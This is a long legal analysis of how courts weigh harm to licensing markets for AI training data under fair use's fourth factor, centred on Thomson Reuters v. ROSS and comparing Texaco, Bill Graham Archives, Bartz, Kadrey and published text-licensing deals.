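In 2023 Bibas left the fourth factor to a jury. According to Frankfurt Kurnit, one reason was that he was unsure whether Thomson Reuters had ever meant to sell training licenses for its headnotes. Skadden says he also left jurors to decide whether protecting the creator or the copier would benefit the public more.

The doubt about Thomson Reuters's intentions was reasonable, because a company that never meant to sell training licenses has lost no fees in any ordinary sense. Its intentions are a question of fact, so a jury could have heard witnesses testify about its plans and decided whether to believe them.

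By February 2025 Bibas no longer thought it mattered whether Thomson Reuters had used the headnotes to train its own search tools, because the effect on a potential market for training data was enough. He quoted the *Campbell* test and wrote that at least one potential derivative market, data to train legal AIs, was "obvious". According to Mondaq, that market counted because ROSS had failed to show that it did not exist.

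Fair use mixes questions of fact and law. According to Jenner & Block, Bibas justified deciding the case without a jury by concluding that the parties' real dispute was over how the law applied to facts they largely accepted, not over historical facts, intentions or predictions.

That describes the argument about transformative use well, since both sides knew what ROSS had done with the headnotes and disagreed about what to call it, but it is less convincing for the licensing market. Whether Thomson Reuters would have sold training licenses depends on its intentions, and whether anyone would have bought them is a prediction. In *Google v. Oracle*, the Supreme Court gave harm to actual or potential markets as an example of a factual question that can arise in a fair-use dispute. Bibas avoided that question by treating the owner's intentions as irrelevant and requiring ROSS to prove that no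 potential market existed.

*Campbell* gives only partial support for this. The record there contained no evidence about the market for ordinary rap versions, and the Supreme Court held that this gap prevented 2 Live Crew from winning without a trial, not that Acuff-Rose should win without one. Bibas used a similar gap to rule for Thomson Reuters, even though it had apparently never made a sale in the market at issue. Ordinary procedure allows that, because a party that will have the burden of proof at trial can lose beforehand if it has too little evidence.

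### The "rapidly developing" market of 2026

According to *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026), the Third Circuit agreed with Bibas that the licensing market counted. In the court's words, "the market for licensing headnotes as text to train AI is rapidly developing". The judges also pointed to Thomson Reuters's use of the headnotes to train AI products of its own. They then concluded that the absence of licenses to outside companies does not disprove a market. The last two points are paraphrases, so how far they reach could depend on the court's exact wording.

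Mills is less reliable on the scope of the ruling. According to the article's headline and opening, the ruling means that AI training is not fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. Nothing Mills quotes is that broad, and such a rule would be hard to reconcile with a test in which courts weigh four factors together. The article also seems to say that the Third Circuit affirmed an AI copyright ruling from California, which that court has no power to review.

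The finding that the market is "rapidly developing" matters most because it is the only step that directly concerns sales to anyone outside Thomson Reuters. It fits the *Texaco* test well, since a market that is already developing is likely to be developed, and a court that finds one does not have to guess whether anyone will want the product.

ROSS disputed that any such market existed. According to the Third Circuit's transcript, when Judge Bove asked about it at the hearing, Davies answered for ROSS that there was none because "we are the only ones who used headnotes for AI". Thomson Reuters disagreed, saying it had trained on headnotes itself. But even if Davies was right, at least one company wanted headnotes for training enough to pay contractors to turn them into memos.

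Courts have drawn different conclusions from a copier's own demand. In *Campbell*, one rap version and one request for a license did not prove harm to a rap market. The Second Circuit was more willing to infer a market in *Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018). TVEyes recorded television broadcasts and charged businesses to search them and watch clips. The court reasoned that TVEyes's commercial success showed that customers would pay for this kind of access, so there was a market Fox could have exploited. ROSS's case falls between the two, because TVEyes's customers paid to watch Fox's programs, while ROSS's customers paid for a search engine built partly with headnotes they never saw.

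The evidence also looks stronger or weaker depending on how broadly a court defines the market. Many publishers now sell text to AI developers, so a market for training text in general clearly exists. A market for headnotes is much harder to find because few companies write them. Bibas defined the market as data to train legal AIs, which is broader than headnotes but narrower than training text in general. The sentence that Mills quotes specifically names headnotes, the hardest market to prove, and Mills mentions no outside buyer for them.

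The court may have inferred a market for this particular work from the general market for training data, which is reasonable up to a point. If developers pay for news articles and textbooks, some would plausibly pay for short, accurate statements of law written by trained editors and linked to the passages that support them. But if growth in the general market were always enough, nearly every owner of text could claim a developing market in its own work, and the requirement that a market be "likely to be developed" would exclude very little.

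The court was right that the absence of licenses does not disprove a potential market. Such a market may have no sales yet, and requiring them would make the word "potential" in the statute meaningless. The absence of licenses is still evidence, but its weight depends on the reason for it. If Thomson Reuters had offered headnotes to AI developers for years and found no buyers, that would be good reason to doubt that a market would develop. But ROSS asked for a license and Thomson Reuters refused, so the absence of licenses is weak evidence about demand.

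### Thomson Reuters's own use of its headnotes

Montgomery-Reeves had already mentioned WestSearch Plus, Westlaw's AI search function, among the facts of the case. By Mills's account, she returned to Thomson Reuters's training of its own tools when she considered the licensing market. Bibas had thought in 2025 that it did not matter whether the company trained those tools on headnotes, but on appeal this training became part of the evidence.

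The fact is relevant. It shows that headnotes are useful for training an AI search tool, and that a company with a choice of material chose them. The *Campbell* test covers uses that creators would "develop" themselves as well as uses they would license, and the fact fits the first half of that test. A novelist who writes her own sequel is using the market for sequels even if she never lets anyone else write one.

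But a license needs a buyer, and a company's use of its own material does not show that one exists. For example, a hospital might train a scheduling tool on its own appointment records. The records are clearly useful to the hospital, but they may be worth nothing to anyone else, or the hospital may consider them too valuable to share.

If headnotes make Westlaw's search better than its rivals', Thomson Reuters has a good reason not to license them. The more it gains from using them exclusively, the higher the fee it would need to license them, at least to competitors.

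Besides lost licensing fees, Thomson Reuters claimed a separate harm, which Baker Botts list as the loss of its exclusive use of its own content for AI training. Its training of WestSearch Plus is direct evidence for that claim, because ROSS's copying ended the exclusivity, but only indirect evidence for the licensing claim. The statute can cover both claims because it includes the "value" of a work as well as its market, and material that only one company may train on is presumably worth more to that company.

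The distinction affects how other owners can use the ruling. A publisher that trains its own AI on its archive can argue that unlicensed copying reduced the value of having the archive to itself. A photographer or novelist who does not train AI cannot make that argument and has to show that someone would pay for a license. If a court treats internal training as proof of a licensing market, it may be assuming buyers that the publisher does not have.

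### Refusing to license a competitor

Thomson Reuters refused to license its content to ROSS, a competitor, and each side could try to use that refusal. ROSS could argue that Thomson Reuters lost no fee, since it would never have accepted one. According to Stevens & Lee, Thomson Reuters argued that ROSS showed bad faith by getting the content through LegalEase after the refusal.

*Campbell* weakens the argument about bad faith. Acuff-Rose had also refused permission, and the Supreme Court wrote in a footnote that a refusal does not weigh against fair use, because fair use requires no permission. A company may ask for a license just to avoid a lawsuit. ROSS's attempts to get into Westlaw with other people's credentials are a better basis for criticizing its conduct than its decision to go ahead after a refusal.

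Case law also weighs against ROSS's own argument that an owner who refuses to sell has no market to lose. In *Castle Rock v. Carol Publishing* (1998), the Second Circuit considered a book of trivia questions about the television comedy *Seinfeld*. The show's owner had expressed little interest in publishing trivia books, but the court still counted the harm because copyright lets owners choose to leave a market alone. The facts of *TVEyes* are closer to ROSS's. TVEyes had approached Fox for a license without success, and the court held that a failed negotiation does not entitle a company to copy without paying.

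These rulings have a practical reason. If refusing a license ended the owner's claim, a company could offer terms it knew the owner would reject and then copy the work for free. Owners would have to accept poor offers to protect their rights.

The refusal is still relevant to what Thomson Reuters lost. Suppose it would sell headnotes for $100,000 a year to an insurance company that wants to train an internal claims tool, but would not sell them to a Westlaw rival at any likely price. Thomson Reuters loses $100,000 in fees if the insurer copies the headnotes without permission, but no fee if ROSS does, because it would never have sold them to ROSS. It may still lose subscribers and its exclusive use of the headnotes, but those harms are different from losing a licensing fee.

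This is a serious problem for the licensing claim, and the *Castle Rock* line of cases does not fully answer it. Those cases establish that an owner may stay out of a market without losing its rights, but not that the owner would have earned anything from the particular copier. The problem is worse if a court applies *Campbell*'s test narrowly. Companies that write headnotes tend to run their own research services, so they probably all have the same reason to refuse a rival. Such creators might therefore not "in general" license headnotes to a direct competitor.

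The comparison with parody is limited, though. The Supreme Court excluded parody licenses from the fourth factor partly because authors should not be able to suppress criticism of their work by withholding permission. Refusing to supply a competitor is ordinary business, and copyright law provides no similar reason to override that refusal.

Thomson Reuters can also point to lost fees from buyers other than ROSS. Courts consider what would happen if copying like ROSS's became widespread, and companies that don't compete with Thomson Reuters would copy too. If everyone could train on headnotes for free, the insurer in the example would stop paying its $100,000. On this view, Thomson Reuters loses fees from buyers it would have accepted, so its refusal to license to ROSS does not matter. The argument is sound, but it requires that such buyers exist, so Thomson Reuters is again relying on the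 finding that a market was developing.

### The date for judging the market

ROSS finished copying before the lawsuit began in May 2020, and the Third Circuit ruled more than six years later. In between, the public release of ChatGPT in November 2022 set off a rush to build AI products, which greatly increased demand for training text. A court would therefore have found a much smaller licensing market at the time of ROSS's copying than in 2026.

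In the sentence Mills quotes, the market "is" rapidly developing. The present tense suggests the court was willing to consider the market as it stood when it ruled, but it is weak evidence for a rule about timing. Neither the quotation nor Mills's paraphrases show the court choosing a date.

*Texaco* contains the clearest discussion of how the fair-use analysis can change as a licensing market develops. In 1973 a federal court had held in *Williams & Wilkins v. United States* that government medical libraries could photocopy journal articles for researchers. The *Texaco* majority reasoned that, whatever was true before publishers could easily sell photocopying licenses, it was now appropriate to count the lost fees. So the same kind of copying can become harder to defend as paying for it becomes easier. But the clearance center was already operating when Texaco's scientist made his copies,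 so the court did not have to decide whether to count a market that appears after the copying but before the judgment.

Using the date of judgment would have odd results. Suppose two developers copy the same text on the same day in 2018. One owner sues at once and the court rules in 2020, when hardly anyone sells training licenses. The other case is not decided until 2026, when many companies sell them. The first developer might win the fourth factor and the second might lose it for the same conduct. Owners would also have a reason to sign licensing deals while a lawsuit was pending.

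The fourth factor concerns the effect of the use, but ROSS had been out of business for five years by the time of the ruling, so its copying can hardly have reduced the fees that AI developers would pay in 2026. The finding about the current market makes more sense as an answer to what would happen if many companies copied headnotes today, which has more to do with the precedent than with ROSS.

Looking only at sales on the day of the copying would be just as unsatisfactory. The first company to use a new technology would nearly always find no market to harm, even if everyone in the industry could see that licensing was about to begin. That would excuse the earliest copiers and leave "potential" with little meaning.

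A better approach is to consider what market was likely when the copying took place, and to treat later events as evidence of that. Growth by 2026 would help to show that a market was foreseeable in the late 2010s, but would not prove it, because few people then predicted how much AI companies would spend on text. If a developer is still training on the material when the court rules, the current market is relevant to the continuing copying.

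Thomson Reuters would probably also have had a reasonable case under this approach. If Cendali was right that Thomson Reuters began training on headnotes before ROSS existed, their value as training data was apparent before the copying. ROSS also asked for a license before the copying, which shows that at least one company wanted access. Neither fact depends on the boom that followed ChatGPT. They make it plausible that a market was developing in the late 2010s, though they do not show that it was developing rapidly.

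### Licensing harm as a separate ground

The Third Circuit also found against ROSS on substitution, so it is unclear how much the licensing market contributed to the result. Brinsa attributes the fourth-factor finding entirely to ROSS building a substitute in Westlaw's own market, while Mills reads the opinion as holding that an emerging licensing market is enough to turn the factor against a copier.

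Montgomery-Reeves's summary at the start of the opinion is closer to Brinsa's emphasis. There, the judge bases the outcome on originality, direct competition and similar purpose, and does not mention licenses. If the judge had considered the lost training fees a main reason for the decision, the summary would probably have included them.

Thomson Reuters also grouped the harms together. According to Baker Botts, it argued that the relevant market included both Westlaw and related uses of its content, such as its own AI development, training and licensing. Bibas had separated the markets more sharply in 2025, identifying legal-research platforms as the original market and training data as a derivative one.

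The Third Circuit's opinion is best read as recognizing licensing harm as real harm and using it as an additional reason for a conclusion that substitution already supported. The sentence Mills quotes establishes that a market exists, but not that harm to that market would have decided the factor if ROSS had taken no customers from Westlaw. In *Texaco*, by contrast, the majority stated that it relied primarily on lost licensing revenue and only to a minor extent on lost subscriptions.

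The Supreme Court has long held that when a decision rests on two grounds, courts may not dismiss either as a passing remark. So even if licensing harm was an additional reason, Thomson Reuters's supporters can cite that finding as part of the holding, provided that the judges treated it as a separate ground. Lawyers for AI developers will argue that the judges did not, and that they never had to consider licensing harm alone.

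If an insurance company trained a claims tool on headnotes, its employees might keep all their Westlaw subscriptions. The tool would then not substitute for Westlaw, and Thomson Reuters would lose only the unpaid license fee. A court would have to decide whether that loss counts on its own or only supports a finding of substitution. If it counts on its own, the fourth factor could go against the insurer, as it did against ROSS. Otherwise, the insurer might win the factor even though it copied the same headnotes.

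## Whether counting lost license fees is circular

Critics say that counting lost license fees as market harm is circular, because an unpaid training fee is a loss only if the developer owed it, and a court cannot know that until it decides whether the use was fair. ROSS and its supporters made this objection on appeal, and judges have disagreed about it since at least the 1990s.

Suppose a publisher of gardening manuals would charge $100,000 for a license to train an AI plant-care assistant on them. A developer buys one set of the manuals, scans it and trains the assistant without a license. If that is fair use, the developer needed no license and the publisher has lost nothing, but if it isn't, the publisher has lost $100,000. The court wants to measure the loss to decide whether the use is fair, but the size of the loss depends on that decision.

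A judge who thinks the use is fair will find no lost license fees, while a judge who thinks it is unfair will find a large loss, and either can cite the finding as support. Lost sales do not depend on the fair-use ruling. If a hundred gardeners each use the assistant instead of buying a $40 manual, the publisher loses $4,000 in sales. The court still has to ask whether the copying caused that loss, but it can do so without first deciding whether the use was fair.

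The problem arises in nearly every fair-use case, because a defendant who had paid for the use would not need the defense.

### The majority and the dissent in *Texaco*

In *Texaco*, a 1994 case about photocopied journal articles, the Second Circuit's judges argued about whether counting lost license fees is circular. The majority admitted that if courts always counted the unpaid fee, the fourth factor would always favor the owner. It responded by counting only markets that are traditional, reasonable or likely to be developed. It also said the reasoning is circular only if the availability of payment is "conclusive against fair use". On this view, an easy way to pay makes unpaid copying less fair, but the copier may still win on other grounds.

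That last reply is weaker than it sounds, because giving the fee less weight does not make it better evidence. The judge in the gardening case would count the $100,000 only if the judge already leaned against the developer, so counting it just confirms that leaning. The majority had a stronger argument when it said that an easy way to pay makes copying less fair. A court can find out whether the developer could have bought a license without first deciding whether the developer needed one. But this argument concerns the copier's alternatives, so it fits better under the first factor, where courts ask what justified the copying.

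Judge Dennis Jacobs dissented, concluding that the fourth factor favored Texaco. He wrote that the market for photocopying licenses would not "crystallize" unless courts rejected Texaco's fair-use defense, but if the other factors favored Texaco, the court could not reject that defense unless there was already a market to harm. Only a fraction of journal publishers had tried to collect such fees, and he saw no real agreement among publishers that they should.

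Jacobs noticed that court rulings help create the markets that courts later find. Once an appeals court counts unpaid training fees, cautious developers will buy more licenses, and the next judge will see a stronger market. A judge who predicts that a market is "likely to be developed" is therefore partly predicting the effect of the ruling. Jacobs's dissent still leaves room for counting lost fees where most owners already sell licenses and most users buy them, because he objected that photocopying licenses were not yet a normal market.

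### Deals with other buyers

Some courts have tried to avoid this circularity by looking at what other people pay. In *Princeton University Press v. Michigan Document Services* (1996), a copy shop sold students bound excerpts from books without paying the publishers. Other shops paid, and the three publishers who sued were collecting permission fees at a rate of nearly $500,000 a year. The Sixth Circuit counted the copy shop's unpaid fees as harm.

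The Eleventh Circuit drew the opposite inference from missing licenses in *Cambridge University Press v. Patton* (2014), a case about excerpts that Georgia State University posted online for its students. If a publisher had not offered a license for digital excerpts of a book, the court inferred that the publisher expected little demand for one. The court also said that the existence of a license does not by itself defeat fair use. Thomson Reuters did not offer a license either, but it had turned away at least one interested customer, so the inference fits its case badly.

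Evidence of this kind is stronger than a bare claim that the defendant should have paid, but relying on it is still partly circular. Suppose three other developers each pay the gardening publisher $100,000 a year. One wants the publisher's clean digital files, which are not sold in shops. The other two already own the manuals and pay only because they fear a lawsuit. If a court rules that training is fair use, the first will keep paying and the other two will stop. The publisher will lose $200,000 a year, but only because the court has held that those two developers didn't need a license.

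Matthew Sag relies on this distinction in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), filed in the copyright litigation against OpenAI in New York. He argues that licenses that grant access or avoid litigation do not establish a broader market. This is a fair warning against reading too much into a list of deals, but some deals are still useful evidence. A price paid for access shows that the material is useful for training, and many contracts probably cover both access and permission.

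ROSS's request for a license is good evidence that headnotes had value as training data, but weaker evidence of a market in permission alone. Westlaw's headnotes require a subscription, which Westlaw would not knowingly sell to a rival, so ROSS needed access as well as permission. It would have had reason to pay for access even if everyone agreed that training was fair use.

### *Bill Graham Archives* and transformative markets

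Another way to avoid the circularity is to decide which markets belong to the copyright owner before looking at any fees. The leading case is *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006). Dorling Kindersley published an illustrated history of the rock band the Grateful Dead, which reproduced seven concert posters and tickets, much reduced in size, on a timeline. It had asked the copyright owner for permission, but the two sides could not agree on a fee, and it printed the images anyway.

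The owner had a real licensing business, so its claim would have passed the *Texaco* test fairly easily. The Second Circuit still found no market harm. It held that using the posters as historical records was transformative, and that losing fees in a "transformative market" is not market harm. The court distinguished *Texaco* because the photocopying in that case was not transformative. It added that a publisher's willingness to pay for some images does not prevent it from making fair use of them instead.

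The rule came partly from *Castle Rock*, the *Seinfeld* trivia case. The court protected an owner's choice to stay out of a market, but said an owner cannot close off parody, news reporting or other transformative uses by starting to license them. In *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014), which concerned a searchable database of scanned library books, the Second Circuit went further and said lost licensing revenue counts only when the use substitutes for the original.

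This approach does break the circle, because the court decides whether the use is transformative by looking at the copier's purpose, not the fee, and that answer determines whether the fee counts. In the gardening example, the $100,000 may count if the assistant mostly gives the same advice as the manuals to the same gardeners, but it would not if the developer used the manuals to study how garden writing has changed since 1950.

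The drawback is that the fourth factor then depends largely on the first. A court will exclude the lost fees if it has already found the use transformative under the first factor and count them if it has not, so the licensing claim mostly repeats the earlier finding. Courts should therefore be wary of treating an unpaid fee as a separate reason to reject fair use when the copier has already lost the first factor.

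### *Bartz* and *Kadrey*

Two federal judges in San Francisco applied this reasoning to AI training in June 2025. Both cases concerned large language models, the generative systems behind chatbots, and both judges found the training highly transformative.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued the developer of the Claude models for training on their books. They argued that the training would displace an emerging market for training licenses, and Anthropic replied that such a market was impractical. Judge William Alsup accepted that a market could develop but wrote that it was "not one the Copyright Act entitles Authors to exploit". On that reasoning, better evidence of licensing would not have helped the authors. Alsup did not excuse Anthropic's separate library of pirated books, and the company later settled the claims over it.

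Judge Vince Chhabria reached the same result in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by thirteen authors, but explicitly based it on circularity. He reasoned that every fair-use plaintiff loses a potential market if that market is defined as the fees for the disputed use. He therefore refused to count lost fees for a transformative purpose, "to prevent the fourth factor analysis from becoming circular". He relied on *Tresóna Multimedia v. Burbank High School*, a 2020 Ninth Circuit decision about a school choir's use of pop songs. Ninth Circuit rulings bind federal trial judges in California, so Chhabria had less freedom on this point than the Third Circuit did.

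Chhabria thought that authors with better evidence could often defeat fair use by proving market dilution, meaning that a flood of AI-made works competes with their own. If training was as necessary as the companies claimed, he wrote, they would find a way to pay copyright owners. In his account, developers would buy licenses because a harm other than lost license fees had made unlicensed training illegal. This reasoning is not circular, because the fees follow from the finding of harm and are not evidence for it.

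### The Copyright Office's test

The US Copyright Office had taken a different view in a May 2025 report on generative AI training. Where licensing markets can meet developers' needs, it wrote, "unlicensed use will be disfavored under the fourth factor". But if the barriers to licensing some kinds of work cannot be overcome, the Office said, there is no functioning market to harm, and the factor may favor the developer.

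The Office thought that training a general model on a large and diverse dataset would often be transformative. Unlike *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, however, its statement about licensing makes no exception for transformative training. Alsup assumed that a licensing market could develop but gave it no weight, while the Office treats a workable market as nearly decisive on this factor. The Office released the report as a pre-publication version, and it does not bind courts.

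The Office's approach follows *Texaco*'s reasoning about how easily the copier could have paid, and it also has support in legal theory. The Association of American Publishers (2025), which supported Thomson Reuters in the ROSS appeal, cites Wendy Gordon's 1982 article on fair use as a response to market failure. Gordon argued that fair use is most useful where owners and users cannot reach a worthwhile bargain, for instance because finding the owner would cost more than the use is worth. When bargaining costs little, that reason for excusing the copier disappears.

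The feasibility of licensing shows whether a user could have bought a license, but not whether the user should have needed one. Suppose a website lets critics pay $5 to quote two sentences from a novel. Even though paying is easy, few people would conclude that a critic who quotes without paying has harmed the novelist in a way copyright law should recognize. Under *Bill Graham Archives*, the quotation is free because criticism is a use the novelist does not control.

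The outcome of the test also depends heavily on how much material a developer needs. Sag argues in the OpenAI case that licensing content at internet scale is impossible. If so, a developer that trains on billions of web pages could do fairly well even under the Office's approach. ROSS could not have used that argument because it wanted one kind of text from one owner, and the owner's refusal had nothing to do with the cost of bargaining.

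### The arguments from ROSS's supporters and opponents

Among the amicus briefs, which non-parties file to advise the court, the most direct reply to the circularity objection came from fifteen law professors and other scholars supporting Thomson Reuters. In *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors*, Aistars, Brauneis and colleagues (2025) agree that an owner cannot rely only on the fee it would have earned from the defendant, because the fourth factor would then favor the owner every time. They argue that evidence of a wider market removes this risk of circularity, and they list recent AI licensing deals.

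One of their precedents, *Ringgold v. Black Entertainment Television* (1997), fits this argument well. The broadcaster had shown the artist Faith Ringgold's story quilt as part of the set of a television comedy. Ringgold pointed to a market for licensing her quilts to film and television, and to a request for such a license that she had turned down. The Second Circuit overturned a ruling for the broadcaster and sent the case back. Ringgold's evidence came from another prospective buyer, so it did not depend on the broadcaster's own failure to pay.

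*TVEyes*, their other main example, fits less well. The court inferred from TVEyes's revenue that the company should have been willing to pay for a license, so the lost fee it counted was again the defendant's own. The revenue shows that the use was valuable, but so are many fair uses.

Aistars and colleagues also do not discuss the California judges' refusal to count lost training fees in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, although Chhabria based his refusal on the circularity objection they were answering. They distinguish both cases in a footnote because those cases involved generative AI with many uses, while ROSS's system had only one, competing with Westlaw. They cite *Kadrey* for the idea that an AI product can harm a market without reproducing the original text.

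Two trade groups made broader claims about the market. The Association of American Publishers argued that fair use gives developers no "free ride" where a market for training data exists or is likely to develop. The AI Coalition for Data Integrity, which filed with the Writers Guild of America West and others, argued that ROSS had undermined an "established" licensing market for training data, a stronger term than the Third Circuit's "rapidly developing".

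Publishers have their own reasons to limit the fourth factor. In the same brief, the Association of American Publishers notes that its industry regularly relies on fair use and cites *Bill Graham Archives* as an example. A rule that counted every feasible license fee would help publishers when AI companies copy their books but hurt them when they print old posters in histories or quote letters in biographies. Their argument therefore has to distinguish the two kinds of copying, and they do this under the first factor by denying that AI training is transformative.

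Tushnet (2025), in *A couple of Third Circuit amicus briefs*, announced a brief for ROSS written with fellow law professors Sag, Edward Lee, Pamela Samuelson and Christopher Sprigman. Aistars and colleagues quote the brief as calling ROSS's copying a "nonexpressive use", meaning that ROSS wanted the facts and ideas in the headnotes, not their wording. Other supporters of ROSS argued that the fourth factor covers only harm to markets for protected expression. Together, these points offer another way to avoid the circularity, by asking what the license fee would have paid for. If it would have paid for facts, its loss is not a copyright harm, even if the facts were valuable.

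The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2025), a digital rights group, also filed a brief supporting ROSS, with the American Library Association, the Internet Archive and others. Libraries have a practical interest in the question because the court in *HathiTrust* rejected a similar claim for lost fees over their searchable database.

The argument about facts is good in principle, but the evidence in ROSS's case weakens it. Some of what ROSS gained was arguably factual, such as the link between a point of law and the passage that supports it. But the memo writers also took the headnotes' wording, and part of a license fee would have paid for that. Aistars and colleagues reply more generally that a copier cannot take protected text just because it wants the facts in it. They cite *Tiffany Design v. Reno-Tahoe Specialty* (1999), in which a company scanned a photograph of the Las Vegas Strip and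 cut out buildings for its own picture. The court rejected the company's defense that it wanted only the buildings, which were facts.

### The Third Circuit's silence and the California rulings

The Third Circuit seems not to have addressed the circularity objection. The reasons Mills reports for the court's licensing finding respond to ROSS's claim that there was no market, but they don't explain why Thomson Reuters would be entitled to fees in that market if ROSS's use were fair. Brinsa doesn't report an answer from the court either.

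The court apparently does not address circularity in its discussion of licensing, but its findings on the first factor answer the objection. According to Sterne Kessler, ROSS argued at the hearing that its "so transformational" AI narrowed the fourth factor. This argument is close to the rule in *Bill Graham Archives*, which depends entirely on the use being transformative. The panel saw almost no new purpose in ROSS's use, so ROSS could not benefit from that rule. The case then looks like *Texaco*, where the copying had no new purpose and the court counted the lost fees.

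Read this way, the Third Circuit's result is compatible with the two California rulings. Alsup and Chhabria refused to count lost license fees when the training was highly transformative, while the Third Circuit counted them when it was barely transformative. Alsup had himself distinguished Bibas's 2025 decision, which the Third Circuit later affirmed on much the same facts. In a passage that Aistars and colleagues quote, he noted that ROSS had trained "a competing AI tool for finding court opinions", not a system that writes new content.

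The two rulings are harder to reconcile on method. Chhabria described Meta's purpose as training its models, which he called innovative tools with a wide range of functions. The Third Circuit looked instead at what lawyers would do with ROSS's finished product. A judge who defines the purpose as training is more likely to find something new, and so to exclude the license fee, than a judge who defines it by what customers do with the product. The two approaches led to similar answers for ROSS because its system had only one function, but they could easily lead to different answers for a chatbot that answers legal questions, drafts contracts and writes poems.

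Courts have also given little guidance on uses that are somewhat transformative. *Bill Graham Archives* treats a use as either inside or outside a transformative market, whereas courts since *Warhol* have treated a new purpose as a matter of degree. In *TVEyes*, the most useful precedent here, the Second Circuit found that letting customers search for and watch clips was modestly transformative but still counted Fox's lost fees. That supports counting Thomson Reuters's lost fees too, although TVEyes, unlike ROSS, showed its customers the copied material.

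Sag's brief in the OpenAI case suggests how lawyers may distinguish the two lines of cases. He filed it a month after the Third Circuit's decision, and in one heading he states that owners "cannot control markets for transformative uses". He cites the ROSS decision on only one page, in a passage about lawful access to works rather than in his discussion of licensing. Opponents can cite the Third Circuit's finding of a developing market against him, but they will first have to persuade the judge that training a general chatbot is no more transformative than training ROSS's search engine.

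## Proving or disproving a licensing market

If lost training fees can count as market harm, one side must still prove that someone would have paid them or that nobody would. In this case, the burden fell on ROSS, the copier. Roy Kaufman, an executive at the Copyright Clearance Center, which sells collective licenses for publishers' works, predicted in *Copyright's Big Win in the First Decided US Artificial Intelligence Case* that later defendants would find this burden harder to meet as AI companies signed more deals. His employer profits from such deals, but he is probably right, because a defendant now has to explain why the many contracts already signed don't show that a market exists.

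Some licensing contracts are much stronger evidence of a market than others. The best evidence would be a signed license for the same kind of work as the one in dispute, at a stated price, that covers only training. Few published deals are close to this, and most of the well-known ones are for news.

### What Thomson Reuters could show

Thomson Reuters had apparently never sold a license to train on headnotes, so it had to rely on less direct evidence. In its appeal brief, parts of which are sealed, Thomson Reuters (2025) pointed to:

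- its AI expert, Jonathan Krein, on existing markets for other training content
- an admission by ROSS's own market expert, Alan Cox
- its own use of Westlaw content to train an algorithm
- other legal-research companies that use AI and might want the content
- ROSS's recognition that other companies would want it
- ROSS's payment to LegalEase for the training memos

Other legal-research companies are at least possible buyers of a license, unlike Thomson Reuters itself. But they compete with Westlaw, and ROSS pointed out that Thomson Reuters has a policy against licensing its content to competitors. Thomson Reuters would therefore have turned away most of the customers in the brief. It replied that it had wanted to enter the AI market at a time that suited it, but a buyer that does not compete with Westlaw would have been much better evidence of a lost licensing fee.

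The payment to LegalEase is more interesting because it was an actual transaction. ROSS had argued that the memos were "never offered at market", and Thomson Reuters answered that ROSS had bought them. According to Sterne Kessler, Thomson Reuters also argued at the hearing that ROSS's payment to a third party, after ROSS was refused a license, was evidence of a potential market.

A copier that pays a substitute supplier shows that it wanted the material and had a budget for it. But LegalEase's writers also found passages and graded them, so ROSS was paying largely for labor. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025), a study of how companies buy and price data, separates payment for work such as annotation from payment for access to a collection. ROSS would have had to pay for most of that work even if the writers had never opened Westlaw. The value of the headnotes to ROSS is therefore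 roughly the difference between what LegalEase charged and what it would have charged to write the questions from judicial opinions alone.

A copier's internal messages can be better evidence about a licensing market than its invoices. A request for a license shows some interest, but a company may ask only to learn the price or avoid a dispute. Messages about budgets and alternatives show how seriously it considered paying. In *Market-Based Licensing for Publishers' Works Is Feasible. Big Tech Agrees*, Stratton (2025) quotes a New York Times report that managers at Meta discussed buying the publisher Simon & Schuster to obtain long texts and said that negotiating licenses would take too long. The discussion of buying the publisher suggests that the texts were worth a lot to Meta, but the comment about negotiations supports developers who say that licensing is too slow.

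### Published deals for text

*The Economics of AI Training Data* contains one of the few systematic counts of the wider market. It uses public announcements, company filings and media reports to document the structure, payment terms and exclusivity of 78 deals from 2020 to 2025 for several kinds of data, including text. It finds a relatively concentrated market in which large deals usually involve a fixed fee for time-limited access to a collection.

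The study describes its sample as "incomplete but representative". The claim that it is representative is doubtful, because most data deals are private and companies are more likely to announce a contract with a famous newspaper than a small purchase of specialist text. The count is good evidence that developers buy data, but it provides little evidence about demand for something like headnotes.

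The table below lists some of the better-documented deals for text, along with two that involve legal publishers. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (2026) gives the Reddit price, *The Economics of AI Training Data* gives the News Corp price, and Barcott's *How the Emerging Market for AI Training Data* (2025) gives the HarperCollins price. The other entries come from company announcements and trade reports.

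| Date | Parties | Price and term | What the buyer obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Reddit and Google | $60 million a year | Users' posts, for training and other uses |
| May 2024 | News Corp and OpenAI | Over $250 million for five years | News articles, for training and display |
| November 2024 | HarperCollins and Microsoft | $5,000 per title for three years | Some nonfiction books, for training |
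| January 2025 | Agence France-Presse and Mistral | None announced | News, for a chatbot's answers |
| Fiscal year 2025 | Wiley and its AI customers | $40 million in revenue for the year | Academic and professional publications, for AI uses |
| May 2025 | The New York Times and Amazon | None announced | News and other articles, for training and display |
| June 2025 | LexisNexis and Harvey | None announced | Legal content and technology, for Harvey's legal AI platform |
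| September 2025 | Thomson Reuters, Icertis and Accenture | None announced | Thomson Reuters content, for AI contract tools |

The HarperCollins deal is the most useful for a court because it has a price per work, a fixed term and a clear purpose. Barcott reports that HarperCollins needed authors' permission and that the Authors Guild revealed the terms after authors came forward. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) gives the price as a one-time, non-negotiable fee of $2,500 per book, not $5,000. Both figures can be right if the author and publisher split the $5,000 equally. In that case, a court that used only the $2,500 figure would understate what the buyer paid by half.

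Google's deal with Reddit is larger but harder to interpret as evidence of a licensing market. Reddit's users generally keep the copyright in their posts and license them to the company, so Google was paying largely for a reliable supply of posts rather than for permission from the copyright owners.

The two legal deals look closest to ROSS's case, and Thomson Reuters's supporters cited both in the appeal. But both deals put legal content into a product that customers use, and neither announcement establishes a price for training on editorial notes. The supporters also cited a grant to two legal nonprofits to explore AI tools, which is not a license. The two deals show that legal publishers will supply AI companies if the terms suit them, and they weaken any argument that legal content is too specialized to sell.

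### Licenses to train and licenses to display

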